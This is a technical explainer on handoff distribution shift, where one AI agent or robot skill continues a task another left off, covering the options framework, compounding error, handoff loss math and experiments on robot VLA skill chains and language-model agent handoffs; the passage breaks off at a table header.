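# Handoff Distribution Shift Between AI Agents

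## What one agent hands to the next

Handoff distribution shift is a failure that can occur when one AI agent, the sender, stops partway through a task and another, the receiver, continues it. The sender may have done its part correctly, and the receiver may be reliable in the situations it usually starts from. The receiver fails because the sender leaves it in a different kind of situation. Roboticists were the first to encounter the problem, when they ran separately trained movements in sequence. Since 2025, researchers have also studied it in systems where a language model directs robot policies, and in language models that continue each other's work.

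In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) had a simulated robot arm open the middle drawer and then push a plate to the front of the stove. The arm did either task reliably in a fresh scene. After opening the drawer, though, it failed to push the plate ten times out of ten, even when the experimenters first moved it back to its usual starting pose. The open drawer stuck out into the arm's path to the plate.

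In the other case, from software, KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, had a coding agent start fixing a reported bug, interrupted it, froze the files, and asked a second agent to finish. One of their stopping points comes just after the first agent has seen a test fail and changed the code in response. In a sample note, the first agent reports that it changed how the program normalizes a value, that the test still fails on an edge case, and that it was unclear whether the change broke anything else. Without the note, the second agent sees a changed function and the original bug report, and has to work out the rest.

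Both cases can be scored the same way, as an unfinished task, but the arm fails because it faces a scene unlike the ones it learned from, and the coding agent fails because it lacks facts that the sender had. The inherited work can also be bad. At 10 of the 181 points where KC and Budathoki interrupted the sender, its edits had broken tests that passed before. More varied training might help the arm, but it will not recover a lost test result, and a fuller note does not undo a harmful edit.

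### Agents, policies and distribution shift

The vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act from reward. At each time step, an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action based on it. The state is the full situation, which for the arm consists of its joint angles and the positions of the drawer, the plate and everything else in the scene. A policy is the rule the agent acts by, a function π(s, a) that gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

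The policy in the drawer case is π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a version for simulated household chores, which they describe in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*. A pretrained vision-language network takes in the instruction, the robot's sensed joint positions, and three camera views, one from the head and one from each wrist. Another component, the action expert, generates the motor commands. The training data are recordings of people steering the robot by remote control, which the researchers cut into one segment per skill. A skill is a policy for one part of a task, such as opening a door or grasping a can.

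So each skill learns from the starting points that human demonstrators happened to leave. Some kinds of scene are common in those recordings and others never appear. How often each kind occurs is called the distribution, and distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs it receives in use. A model may perform well despite such a difference, but its performance on familiar inputs is no evidence that it will.

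Compounding error is a related, long-standing problem in imitation learning. A policy makes a small mistake, reaches a state slightly unlike its training data, makes a worse mistake there, and drifts further off. This happens within one policy's run. At a handoff, as Rui and colleagues point out, the sender's end state can be outside the receiver's training distribution even if the sender made no mistake. For example, a drawer-opening skill should leave the drawer open, but the next skill may have been trained only with the drawer closed.

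### Done and ready in the options framework

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, supplied the standard formal account of a policy that runs for a while and then gives way to another. They called it an option and defined it by three components, ⟨I, π, β⟩. For the drawer they would look roughly like this:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start: the drawer is shut and the arm can get at the handle.
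- π, the policy, chooses the movements while the option runs. It reaches, grips and pulls.
- β, the termination condition, gives for every state the probability that the option stops there. It stays at 0 while the drawer is shut or half open and becomes 1 once the drawer is fully open.

To run an option, an agent draws an action from π, observes the resulting state, and stops with the probability β assigns to that state. If it doesn't stop, it draws another action and repeats the process. Once it stops, a higher-level policy picks the next option. In recent robot systems, that policy is often a language model.

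β belongs to the sender and I belongs to the receiver, and nothing in the definition ties the two together. Write A for opening the drawer and B for pushing the plate. A is done in any state s where β_A(s) = 1. B can begin only if s is in I_B. The scene with the drawer hanging open meets the condition for A and, for this arm, lies outside I_B. In the words of Zhang and colleagues, "the predecessor is done, yet the successor is not ready." Readiness, in this sense, is a fact about the receiver and the present state, and no amount of checking the sender's goal will establish it.

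Sutton and colleagues allowed for bad handoffs. Their rule for running option a and then option b skips b if a ends outside b's initiation set. A VLA has no such check. It produces movements for whatever images it receives, so the plate push starts anyway and the arm hits the drawer.

The meaning of "initiation set" also changed somewhat as the idea moved into robotics. In 1999 it limited the states for which a designer had to define a policy. One of the 1999 examples is a hand-written routine for docking a mobile robot with its battery charger, which needs rules only for places from which the charger is in sight. Nobody lists such states by hand for a neural network, so in practice the initiation set is the set of states from which the skill usually succeeds, and researchers have to estimate it, often with a learned model. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues,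 2025), an overview of the field, notes that researchers often assume instead that an option can start anywhere. It also describes a softer version, in which a state belongs to the set to a degree between 0 and 1.

β is untidy in practice too. VLAs lack a reliable stop signal, according to Rui and colleagues, so their system supplies one from outside. Every 200 simulator steps a separate vision-language model looks at the camera images and judges whether the skill has reached its goal, and a step budget cuts off attempts that never get there. (The 1999 framework allows for time limits by letting β depend on everything since the option began, instead of the current state alone.) Suppose the robot must move to a can and then pick it up. A judge who asks only whether the can is in view will wave through a robot standing too far away to grasp it. The researchers therefore wrote arm's reach into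 the goal of the moving skill, which amounts to copying a piece of the grasping skill's I into the moving skill's β.

### What crosses between language-model agents

One robot skill passes the next the physical scene, including the robot's own pose. Language-model agents pass on more. Such an agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it reads text, either writes a message or calls a tool, and then reads the result. Calling a tool means asking the surrounding software to run a command, edit a file or look something up. The transcript records all this, including any reasoning the model wrote along the way.

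The work product, meaning whatever the sender changed in the world, passes to the receiver almost by default; edited files, for example, stay on disk. How much of the transcript goes with it is a design choice. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson et al., 2026) tested this choice by always keeping the files and varying the rest: the full transcript, a summary by the sender, a summary by the receiver, or none of it. In the last condition, the receiver gets the original task and a stock message that a previous agent worked on it and left its file changes in place. With the full transcript, the receiver gets no message that the model has changed.

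KC and Budathoki add a structured note with fixed fields. Software fills in the fields it can read from the logs, such as which files changed and the result of the last test. A model on the sender's side writes the rest, including what remains uncertain and what the receiver may need to roll back.

The remaining items are instructions and permissions. An agent usually works under a system message, which is a block of standing instructions set by the developer, and can use only certain tools. The next agent may receive the conversation without these instructions or permissions.

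### How software carries out a handoff

Several toolkits for building agents now include handoff as a built-in operation. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, the developer lists the agents and can restrict which ones hand off to which. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) uses a shop's support desk as an example. A triage agent can pass a customer to an orders agent or a returns agent, and the returns agent can pass a suspicious case to a fraud agent, which can't hand off to any other agent.

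For each route out of an agent, the framework gives that agent one tool that only transfers control to the target agent. The tool's description is the reason the developer attached to the route, here "Suspected return fraud or abuse," or the target agent's own description if the developer gave none. The model uses these descriptions to choose whether to hand over. If it ends its turn without calling one of these tools, control normally returns to the user.

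In the options framework, the tool call serves as the termination condition β, and the tool's description, a sentence about when to choose the target agent, is the closest thing to an initiation set. The model making the call has to judge whether the target can work from the conversation as it stands.

The agents keep separate sessions and synchronize only user and agent messages, so the receiving agent doesn't see tool calls or their results. Microsoft explains this in the framework's documentation, although it writes earlier on the same page that the receiving agent "has full context of what has been done so far." If the orders agent looks up a parcel and learns that it ships in two days, the refund agent will know this only if the orders agent wrote it in a message.

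Each agent also keeps its own instructions and tools. In Microsoft's example, only the refund agent can issue refunds, and the developer can require a person to approve each one. The triage agent can pass the customer toward the refund agent.

Toolkits differ in what they pass on by default. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the new agent sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer installs a filter. *Multi Agent*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, describes a default that passes on the message history but removes system messages, since instructions about tools or objectives that do not apply to the receiver can easily confuse it. Removing them is sensible, but it means a rule that appears only in the sender's system message does not reach the receiver unless someone repeats it.

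An agent can also call another agent as a tool instead of handing off the conversation. The caller delegates a sub-task, perhaps with only the relevant part of the conversation, gets a result back, and stays responsible for the whole task. Docker's *Handoff Tool* describes the same distinction in Docker's agent software, where `transfer_task` delegates a task and collects the result, while `handoff` lets the receiving agent continue directly with the user.

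The distinction determines which agent owns the task, but not which agent starts from the state another left behind. A planner can call the drawer skill and the plate skill as tools and keep control throughout, but the plate skill will still start in front of an open drawer. In the broader sense, a handoff occurs at that boundary too, because one agent stops there and another continues the same task.

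### Where the robot analogy strains

Researchers on language agents have adopted the options framework quite directly. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable skills for such agents, defines a skill as (C, π, T, R). It matches the applicability condition C to Sutton's I and the termination condition T to β, and adds R, the interface through which other software calls the skill. *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats whole language agents as options that a managing agent can store and reuse. The parallel is good for π and β, since a coding agent acts for many steps and stops on some condition, which may be success, failure or an exhausted budget.

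The parallel is weaker for I, the initiation set. In its place, LAGO has a written specification of the agent's role, goal, permitted tools, expected inputs and outputs, and execution limits. *Skill-Pro* (2026) likewise uses a natural-language activation condition, for example "When the task begins and no prior information or feedback is available." These texts help a manager pick a suitable agent, but they don't measure where the agent succeeds. The survey's C takes in the current observation and the goal but leaves out the interaction history, which both π and T can use. It would therefore give the same result for two handoffs that differ only in their history.

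Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) are more open about the difficulty in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*. Their language agents play NetHack, a dungeon game in which much of the state is hidden, so the researchers define options over interaction histories instead of states. They then set every skill's initiation set to all possible histories. This is formally acceptable because their software will run any skill at any time, just as a language model will continue any text it can read. But an initiation set that contains every history can't be used to detect a bad handoff.

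A deeper difference is that text is part of the state. As *SIRI* (2026) sets out, a language model acts on the task instruction, the accumulated history and the latest observation, all of them text, and does not observe the underlying state of its environment. The transcript therefore both describes the situation and forms part of the receiver's input, so two receivers with identical files but different transcripts start from different states. The plate skill gets no commentary from the drawer skill, but a coding agent may get pages of it from its predecessor, some of it mistaken. This is why KC and Budathoki tell their receivers to treat handoff details as historical notes and to check important claims against the files.

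A coding agent can often recover missing information by rereading files and rerunning tests, though this takes extra work. The VLA in the drawer case can't investigate in a comparable way, and repeats its usual sweep.

Roboticists who train a skill themselves can check which starting scenes its demonstrations contain, but outsiders cannot inspect a commercial language model's training data and generally do not know how many transcripts by other models it included. When such a model does badly after a handoff, distribution shift is one possible explanation. The model may also have lacked information or inherited bad work, and researchers have to vary what it receives to tell these explanations apart.

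## How mismatched end and start states lower the success of a chain

Whichever of these explanations holds, the cost of a handoff is a difference between two success rates. Let p(s) be the receiver's chance of success from state s. Let μ be its start-state distribution, which gives how often it began from each state in training or in its own tests, and let ρ be the end-state distribution of a sender that has succeeded. The handoff loss is

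E_μ[p] − E_ρ[p]

where E_μ[p] is the average of p over states that occur as often as μ prescribes. The first term is the receiver's success rate when tested alone, and the second is its success rate when it takes over from this sender. In the drawer case the first term was high and the second was zero out of ten.

ρ includes only the runs in which the sender succeeded, so a sender that fails often does not increase the loss. For two agents, the chain's success rate is exactly the sender's success rate times E_ρ[p].

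### Why distance between states is only a ceiling

The handoff loss is the sum Σ p(s)(μ(s) − ρ(s)) over all states. Only states that are more common under μ can increase the loss, and p(s) is never above 1, so the loss is at most the sum of μ(s) − ρ(s) over those states. This upper bound is the total variation distance between μ and ρ, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no state in common. The loss equals this distance only if the receiver always succeeds from states that are more common under μ and always fails from states that are more common under ρ.

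The ceiling on the loss drops further if p varies little. Adding a constant to p changes both averages equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so only the spread of p matters. If the receiver's chance of success is between 20% and 95% from every starting state, the loss is at most 0.75 times the distance.

A large distance can therefore be harmless. Suppose every demonstration of the plate push began with a cupboard closed, but the sender always leaves it open. The two distributions have no state in common, so the distance is 1. But if the cupboard is out of the arm's way and its appearance doesn't affect the policy's actions, p is the same whether it is open or closed, and the loss is 0.

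The distance is even less informative for continuous quantities such as joint angles, since two sets of poses can differ by a fraction of a millimeter and still share no exact state. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) discuss a similar difficulty in comparing a learned policy with its teacher in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They note that the comparison can be relaxed by counting only differences that affect the averages of relevant value functions, which estimate future reward. Handoff loss is the extreme case, since it compares the averages of only one function, p.

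The loss can also be negative, meaning that the mismatch raises the chain's success. This happens when the sender tends to leave states that are easier than the receiver's usual starting states, for example with the gripper already beside the plate. Some language models also do better when they continue another model's work than when they work alone.

### An invented chain of three agents

In a hypothetical chain of three agents, each agent succeeds 95% of the time from its usual start states. Multiplying these rates gives 0.95³, or about 86%, for the whole chain. This calculation relies on what Klissarov and colleagues call modularity, meaning that a subtask's solution can be reused regardless of exactly how the subtask was solved.

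Now suppose that 30% of the states an agent leaves after succeeding are unfamiliar to the next agent, which succeeds from only 20% of them but from the usual 95% of the rest. Its success rate after the handoff is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.725, so the handoff loss is 22.5 percentage points. The first agent receives no handoff, so its success rate stays at 95%. The three-agent chain therefore succeeds about 50% of the time (0.95 × 0.725 × 0.725).

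Every agent in this chain would score 95% in its own tests. For a chain of ten such agents, multiplying those scores would predict a 60% success rate, but the actual rate would be 5%.

The calculation assumes that the unfamiliar share is 30% at both handoffs. It may well be larger at the second, because side effects pile up: the first agent leaves a drawer open, the second leaves a pan on the counter, and the third has to deal with both. If the first handoff stays as it was and the second gets worse, the results are:

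| Unfamiliar share at the second handoff | Third agent's success rate | Chain's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 40% |
| 70% | 42.5% | 29% |

In this example, the share of unfamiliar starting states grows only slightly if an agent that starts in one also leaves one behind. Most runs in which the second agent starts from an unfamiliar state fail and never reach the third. Only 8% of the second agent's successes began that way, so even if all of these left an unfamiliar state behind, the share would rise from 30% to just 36%, and the chain's success rate would fall to 47%. Side effects that the second agent can tolerate and the third cannot are more dangerous, because they don't stop the run before it reaches the third agent.

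### Controllers as funnels

A chain avoids the loss if every agent reliably ends in a state from which the next one can start. *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek, 1999) describes a robot built on this principle. Its arm held a flat paddle and had to keep a thrown ping-pong ball in the air, bat it over a thin beam, and bring it to rest on the paddle at a chosen spot. No single controller (a fixed rule that turns the ball's motion into paddle movements) could do all of this.

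The designers pictured each controller as a funnel. The wide mouth is the controller's domain, the set of ball positions and velocities from which it brings the ball to its goal, and the narrow end is that goal. One controller "prepares" another if its goal lies inside the other's domain, so a ball that leaves the first funnel lands in the second. The designers worked backward from the controller that holds the ball at the final spot. They added controllers that prepare it, then controllers that prepare those, until the domains together covered most of the space where a ball might arrive.

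This design limits handoff loss by keeping ρ inside the region where p is close to 1. It doesn't require ρ to resemble μ, so the total variation distance between them can be any size.

The robot's program checked the domains in order, starting with the one nearest the final goal, and ran the first controller whose domain contained the ball. It therefore switched to the next controller as soon as the ball entered that controller's domain, even if the current controller hadn't reached its own goal. In options terminology, the receiver's initiation set served as the sender's termination condition. If something knocked the ball back, an earlier controller took over again.

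Where one controller ended in a state the next could not handle, the designers put another controller between them. Juggling leaves the ball bouncing, but the controller for holding it still, called palming, works only when the ball has almost no vertical energy. So they added a catching controller, which accepts a bouncing ball and drains its energy until palming can start.

In the first 60 trials, with carefully introduced balls, the robot succeeded 49 times. It lost the ball five times at the beam and six times between catching and palming. Burridge and colleagues had estimated the domains from a simulator and recorded flights, and real noise sometimes pushed the ball outside them, although in theory it could not leave.

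They then shrank the domain of the catching controller and added low-priority "catchall" controllers with wider domains that they could not prove safe. The stricter condition for starting a catch, together with the fallback, made the robot more reliable but slower. It succeeded in 57 of 60 trials and abandoned and recovered from 52 catches, compared with 6 before, while the average time from crossing the beam to palming rose from 3.9 to 5.8 seconds. Neither change helped much with wild throws. The robot handled 23 out of 60, mainly because it could not reach balls that landed far from its paddle.

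### Compounding error inside one policy

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that compounding error, the drift within a single policy's run, can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a policy trained to imitate an expert chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. If mistakes didn't affect later states, the policy would make about Tε of them over T steps. But one mistake may put it in a state the expert never visited, and in the worst case every later action is also wrong. The chance that the policy has already made a mistake rises with each step, so the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T²ε. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the simple estimate is 0.1 mistakes, while the worst case is about 5.

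If ε were 0, there would be no compounding error, but a handoff could still start the receiving agent in an unfamiliar state with its whole task left to do.

Mistakes caused by the handoff can add to those from compounding error. If the total variation distance between μ and ρ is δ, the handoff can add at most δT mistakes to the receiver's run, since each run contains at most T. With δ = 0.3 and T = 100, that is 30 mistakes, while Ross and Bagnell's general bound for compounding error, T²ε, is 10 when ε = 0.001. Better imitation in the usual states lowers the compounding error bound but not the handoff bound.

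Forward training, one of Ross and Bagnell's remedies, treats a single task as a chain of very short ones. As described in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), it trains a separate policy for each time step on the states that the earlier policies actually lead to. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to the number of steps, T, provided that the expert could recover from a wrong action within a few steps. If a wrong action does lasting damage, the guarantee may be no better than it was without forward training. Ross and colleagues call the method impractical for long tasks because it needs T policies, but this matters little for a chain of three or four agents.

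How fast errors compound depends partly on the kind of action. For discrete choices, such as chess moves or words, existing theory says the growth is at most polynomial in T. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that with continuous actions, such as motor commands, a smooth, deterministic imitator can do exponentially worse in use than its error on the expert's data would suggest, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In their simulations, errors grew less when the policy predicted several actions at once and carried them out before taking in a new observation, a technique roboticists call action chunking.

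Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, question whether compounding error is the main reason chunking helps. They compared policies trained on demonstrators that acted only on the current scene with policies trained on demonstrators that also used what had happened earlier. These policies received only the last two observations. Executing long chunks of actions without a new observation helped mostly when the demonstrator had used its memory. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, measures against compounding error made much less difference. Policies that received a long enough history did best when they observed the scene after every action.

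Failures after a handoff need careful diagnosis, because a robot skill that goes wrong partway through its run may be drifting away from familiar states, or it may lack history that its demonstrators had. A longer action sequence is also a poor remedy for an unfamiliar start, since the skill would choose more of its actions from an image it already misreads.

### When splitting a language model's work pays

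Developers who use language models can often avoid handoffs by letting one agent do the whole job. But a handoff lets the new agent start with a short context (the text a model reads each time it is called). *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) weighs this benefit against the drawbacks of a handoff in a deliberately simple model.

In one example, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Steps fail independently, and the task succeeds only if all of them do. A single agent starts with a context of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps everything it reads, which adds 400 tokens per transaction. In this model, longer contexts never make a step more reliable. With illustrative numbers, a fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps, while a single agent's failure rate per step reaches 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth.

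This extra unreliability is the attention tax. A fresh agent avoids most of it but starts from a 300-token summary, and the information missing from that summary causes a second loss of reliability, the handoff tax, h. Both taxes are measured as −log(success probability), so they can be added instead of multiplied. A tax of 0.02 lowers the chance of success by about 2%.

Splitting wins once the attention taxes it avoids exceed the handoff taxes it incurs. Suppose −log(success probability) rises by λ per token of context, each step adds k tokens, and the summary has s tokens. If every agent handles one step, splitting wins for tasks longer than

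2(h + λs) / (λk)

steps. With h = 0.02 and λ = 0.000005, the result is 21.5, so a single agent is better up to 21 transactions and the chain is better from 22. A handoff after every transaction is still wasteful. For long ledgers the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), here between four and five. And if context length has no effect on reliability, a single agent does at least as well as any chain at every length.

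That last result depends on h not being negative. Anchan and Sen define h by comparing an agent that starts from the summary with one that continues from the full history, then correcting for the unreliability that the longer history causes by its length alone. This definition allows h to be negative, but they assume it is at least 0, meaning that a summary is never better than the full history once length is accounted for. That assumption could be false, because a history may contain a wrong guess that keeps misleading any agent that reads it, and a summary may drop the guess. If h were negative, splitting would help even if long contexts did no harm.

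Their measurements don't show whether a handoff raises or lowers the failure rate. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, process twelve transactions and then run the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once in a new one that began with a handoff note. Excluding percentage fees, steps failed 5.2% of the time in the continued conversation and 2.0% of the time after a medium-length note. After correcting for context length, however, they estimated that the handoff raised the failure rate by 0.026, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.16.

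This h differs from the handoff loss defined above, which uses the receiver's usual start states as its baseline. It also differs from the "handoff tax" of Ganz and colleagues, which concerns one model taking over from another mid-run.

From the measured taxes, Anchan and Sen predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at a ledger length of 10 transactions. At 20 transactions, the chain got the final balance right on 64% of ledgers and the single agent on 49%. At 50 the figures were 18% and 4%, and at 100 they were 10% and 0%. These results fit the prediction, but the experiment included no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so it did not test where the chain starts to do better.

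The fees show how errors in inherited work build up along a chain. Each fee is a percentage of the current balance, so a wrong balance makes the next fee wrong even if the agent calculates it correctly. In the chain, fee failures rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, although every agent's context stayed short. Of the fees after the fiftieth transaction, 3 of 55 failed when the preceding balance was right, compared with 283 of 340 when it was wrong. An agent can finish its part with a wrong balance, so the error passes from note to note.

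## Measured failures between robot skills and their physical causes

Handoff loss is fairly easy to measure in a simulator because it can save the exact state where the sender stopped, restore it many times, and change one thing before the receiver starts. Zhang and colleagues, whose robot arm could not push a plate past an open drawer, ran this kind of test on 64 pairs of skills.

### Body, view and world

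The benchmark, LIBERO-Goal, has ten short tasks at a simulated table, including opening a drawer, pushing a plate and turning on a stove. One frozen π0.5 policy, which the researchers did not train further, performed all ten. They chose 64 ordered pairs in which the two skills handle different objects and ran ten handoffs per pair, 640 in total.

The skills succeeded 98.0% of the time in isolation. When the second skill started directly from where the first ended, success fell to 14.2%. When the arm returned to its starting pose before the second skill, a step called re-homing, success was 82.8%.

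Re-homing corrects only the robot's body. The first skill may also have changed what the cameras show (the view) and where objects physically are (the world). To separate these two effects, Zhang and colleagues restored the same 640 handoffs after re-homing and reran each with the same random seed for the policy's choice of actions. In one set of reruns, they erased the displaced objects from the camera images but left them solid, so the arm could still hit them. In the other, they put the objects back in their usual places.

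| Condition | Success | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in isolation | 98.0% | – |
| Direct handoff | 14.2% | – |
| Arm re-homed | 82.8% | 17.8% |
| Arm re-homed, displaced objects hidden | 84.5% | 17.0% |
| Arm re-homed, displaced objects put back | 92.8% | 2.0% |

The 1.7-point gain from hiding the objects was not statistically significant. Putting them back gained ten points and removed most of the collisions. This also made the images look normal again, but that alone had helped little when the objects were hidden, so most of the ten-point gain must have come from clearing the arm's path.

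The clearest case is pushing the plate while the drawer is open. The arm hit the open drawer in all ten trials even when the drawer was hidden from the cameras. With the drawer closed, the arm pushed the plate successfully in all ten trials. The policy makes its usual sweep whether or not it can see the drawer, so an unfamiliar image does not cause the collisions.

The same open drawer is harmless to some other skills. Of the nine skills that could run after the drawer was opened, five succeeded at most four times out of ten, one did slightly worse than usual, and three succeeded at least nine times out of ten. Turning on the stove worked every time because the arm's path stays clear of the drawer. Nobody could predict these results from the scene alone, so the researchers then recorded the space each skill sweeps through and used it to check handoffs in advance.

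These percentages are not independent shares of the loss. Zhang and colleagues always re-homed the arm before restoring the objects, so the experiment doesn't show how much restoring the objects alone would help. It may also understate the effect of the view, because a normal-looking image can't help when the drawer blocks the arm. A drawer that is visible to the cameras but doesn't obstruct the arm would test this, but Zhang and colleagues report no such condition.

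### How far the arm can be from its usual pose

*Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also measured direct handoffs on LIBERO-Goal, using 71 pairs of tasks and three VLAs. All three models were nearly perfect from a fresh start. After another task, π0.5 succeeded 25.1% of the time, GR00T N1.5 3.4% and OpenVLA-OFT 2.2%. The π0.5 rate is higher than the 14.2% in the other experiment, which used a different set of pairs, but both experiments found a similarly large drop. In a small test on a real arm, π0.5 completed the second task in 6 of 35 trials (17%), compared with 80–100% for each task alone.

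To test how much pose error a skill can tolerate, Wang and colleagues placed the hand on its usual approach to an object and then changed one aspect of its pose at a time. The success rate barely fell when the hand was up to 30 millimeters out of place or pointed up to about 20° in the wrong direction. It was more sensitive to rotation around the hand's own axis. Rotating the hand about 29° one way did not measurably lower the success rate, but 9° the other way lowered it by 20 percentage points.

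Tasks often leave the arm far outside these limits. The hand ended up pointing an average of 31° to 98° away from the direction the next task needed, depending on the first task, and larger errors went with lower success (a correlation of −0.80). One task did worse than its angle would suggest because it left the hand inside the drawer.

The arm's position also affects how strongly the policy responds to its instruction. Wang and colleagues stopped a task at various moments and compared the actions the policy would choose under the old instruction and a new one. As the hand approached the first object, the difference shrank by a factor of ten to a hundred, so the policy would do much the same thing under either instruction. Because these tasks were interrupted partway, the finding may explain less about handoffs after a task is complete.

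Re-homing doesn't always work as well as it did on LIBERO-Goal. *AtomBridge* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) chained simulated laboratory skills, such as opening a thermal cycler (a machine that heats and cools DNA samples) and placing a sample plate in it. Across six sequences and two models, π0 and π0.5, the first skill succeeded in 222 of 240 runs and the second succeeded in none.

They then tried two ways of moving the robot between skills, leaving the objects as they were. A conventional motion planner moved it to a randomly chosen starting pose from the next skill's demonstrations, and the second skill succeeded in 48 of 240 runs. A language-model agent moved it to a pose from shortly before the robot touched anything in the demonstrations, and the second skill succeeded in 187. So the robot's pose accounts for most of the failures at the first handoff, but a pose from the training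 data is not necessarily a good starting pose.

Later steps in these sequences provide weaker evidence about handoffs because one failed step can make the steps after it fail automatically. Pang and colleagues count a step as successful only if its starting conditions hold. For example, a step that opens a lid must start with the lid closed.

### What a changed scene does in BOSS

A year before these experiments, *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributed failures between skills to changes in the camera's view, a problem it called observation space shift. The shift occurs when an earlier skill changes something visible that should not matter to the next skill. For example, a potato in a bowl doesn't affect whether a robot can put the bowl in a cabinet, but a policy trained on empty bowls may fail because the potato is visible.

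The benchmark has 44 single-skill tasks in simulated household scenes. For each task, a program generated versions with one, two and three irrelevant changes, such as an extra object, an open drawer or something in a container. Yang and colleagues tested OpenVLA and three much smaller imitation policies that use different networks to process images and past observations. The table gives average success over the 44 tasks.

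| Policy | Original scene | One change | Three changes | One change, after training on altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with LSTM | 43% | 25% | 23% | 31% |
| ResNet with transformer | 83% | 67% | 49% | 54% |
| Vision transformer | 84% | 74% | 56% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | 81% | 54% | 35% | 54% |

The paper's headline figures are larger, with drops of 67%, 35%, 34% and 54% from one change. Those are relative declines, averaged over only the tasks that got worse, which were between half and two-thirds of the total. Results varied widely between tasks. For OpenVLA, success fell from 100% to zero on two tasks and rose from 65% to 100% on two others.

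BOSS shows that side effects of earlier skills can make later ones fail. It doesn't show that the changed camera image causes these failures, because the program changed the simulated objects themselves. An open drawer looks different and also sticks out. A potato in a bowl changes the bowl's appearance, but it also adds weight and may get in the gripper's way. The researchers found that more changes hurt performance more, and took this as evidence that the amount of visual change matters, but more changes also give the robot more things to bump into.

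Yang and colleagues replayed the original demonstrations in 1,727 altered scenes and kept the replays that succeeded, which gave them 57,000 demonstrations with familiar movements and varied images. The last column of the table shows the results of training on this data. Only the weakest policy improved, while OpenVLA stayed the same and the other two got worse, so unfamiliar images were probably not the whole problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that the policies could not handle such varied images and that no dataset could cover every combination of changes.

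Collisions are another possible explanation. Where a new obstacle blocked the original movement, the replay failed and was left out of the data, so the policies never saw an example of going around one. But obstacles can't explain every failure. If the researchers replayed every original demonstration in every altered scene, about 70% of the replays succeeded, so the old movements still worked in most of those scenes. A policy that fails where the old movement still works is probably reacting to the changed image.

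### Restoring one part of the scene at a time

*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of these failures in chains of three BOSS tasks, such as opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a bowl in the cabinet. It concentrates on ten chains that small imitation policies completed at most 30% of the time. Run alone, the skills had an average success rate of 79%. In the chains, the policies completed the first skill 88.5% of the time, the first two 34.3% of the time, and all three 7.6% of the time.

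A policy succeeded at least once in eight attempts from a normal starting state but failed all eight from the states that an earlier skill had left, so bad luck was not the reason for the failures.

In the next experiment, the simulator moved selected parts of the scene back to their usual positions whenever a skill stalled. Without any reset, the chains succeeded 9.8% of the time.

- Resetting the arm alone gave 13.2%, which is within the noise.
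- Resetting the arm and the drawers gave 21.2%.
- Resetting the arm and the other displaced objects gave 26.8%.
- Resetting everything gave 51.8%.

The full reset helped much more than the separate gains would predict, since those add up to about 35%. This would be expected if some runs have several obstacles and fail unless all are removed. The final 51.8% is also close to the 49% expected from three independent skills that each succeed 79% of the time (0.79³), although the resets also gave stalled skills a second attempt.

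The problems came mostly from displaced drawers and other objects that the next skill did not have to handle. Its target objects were typically within about a centimeter of their usual position.

### Whether the findings conflict

Wagh and colleagues conclude that the robot's own pose is not the bottleneck, whereas re-homing raised success by 68.6 points on LIBERO-Goal. These results are compatible because the software Wagh and colleagues used re-homes the arm after every skill in a chain. Their baseline therefore corresponds to the re-homed condition on LIBERO-Goal, and their "arm only" reset repeats a re-homing that has already happened. Yang and colleagues also return the robot to a neutral position between skills when they test chains, so neither study shows what happens when the arm stays where the last skill left it.

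A further experiment makes the body look less important, even without automatic re-homing. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than the one that ran the 640 handoffs, tested π0.5 on 19 pairs of skills for a simulated two-armed robot, supplying the correct order and moment to switch. When the first skill succeeded, the second also succeeded in 10 of 133 runs. With the robot's pose reset before the second skill, it succeeded in 36 of 121.

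In published tests of π0.5, the second skills in these pairs succeed about 80% of the time in isolation. Against that baseline, the pose reset seems to recover less than a third of the loss, but the baseline is probably too high. The first skills, which no earlier skill had disturbed, succeeded in just 35% of runs, while nearly all of them succeeded 56% to 100% of the time in the published tests. Something about the combined scenes or this version of the model had already lowered performance before any handoff.

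The next table compares the reset experiments. The first three rows show the second skill's success, and the last row shows the success of a whole three-skill chain.

| Study and policy | Arm left in place | Arm reset | Arm and scene reset |
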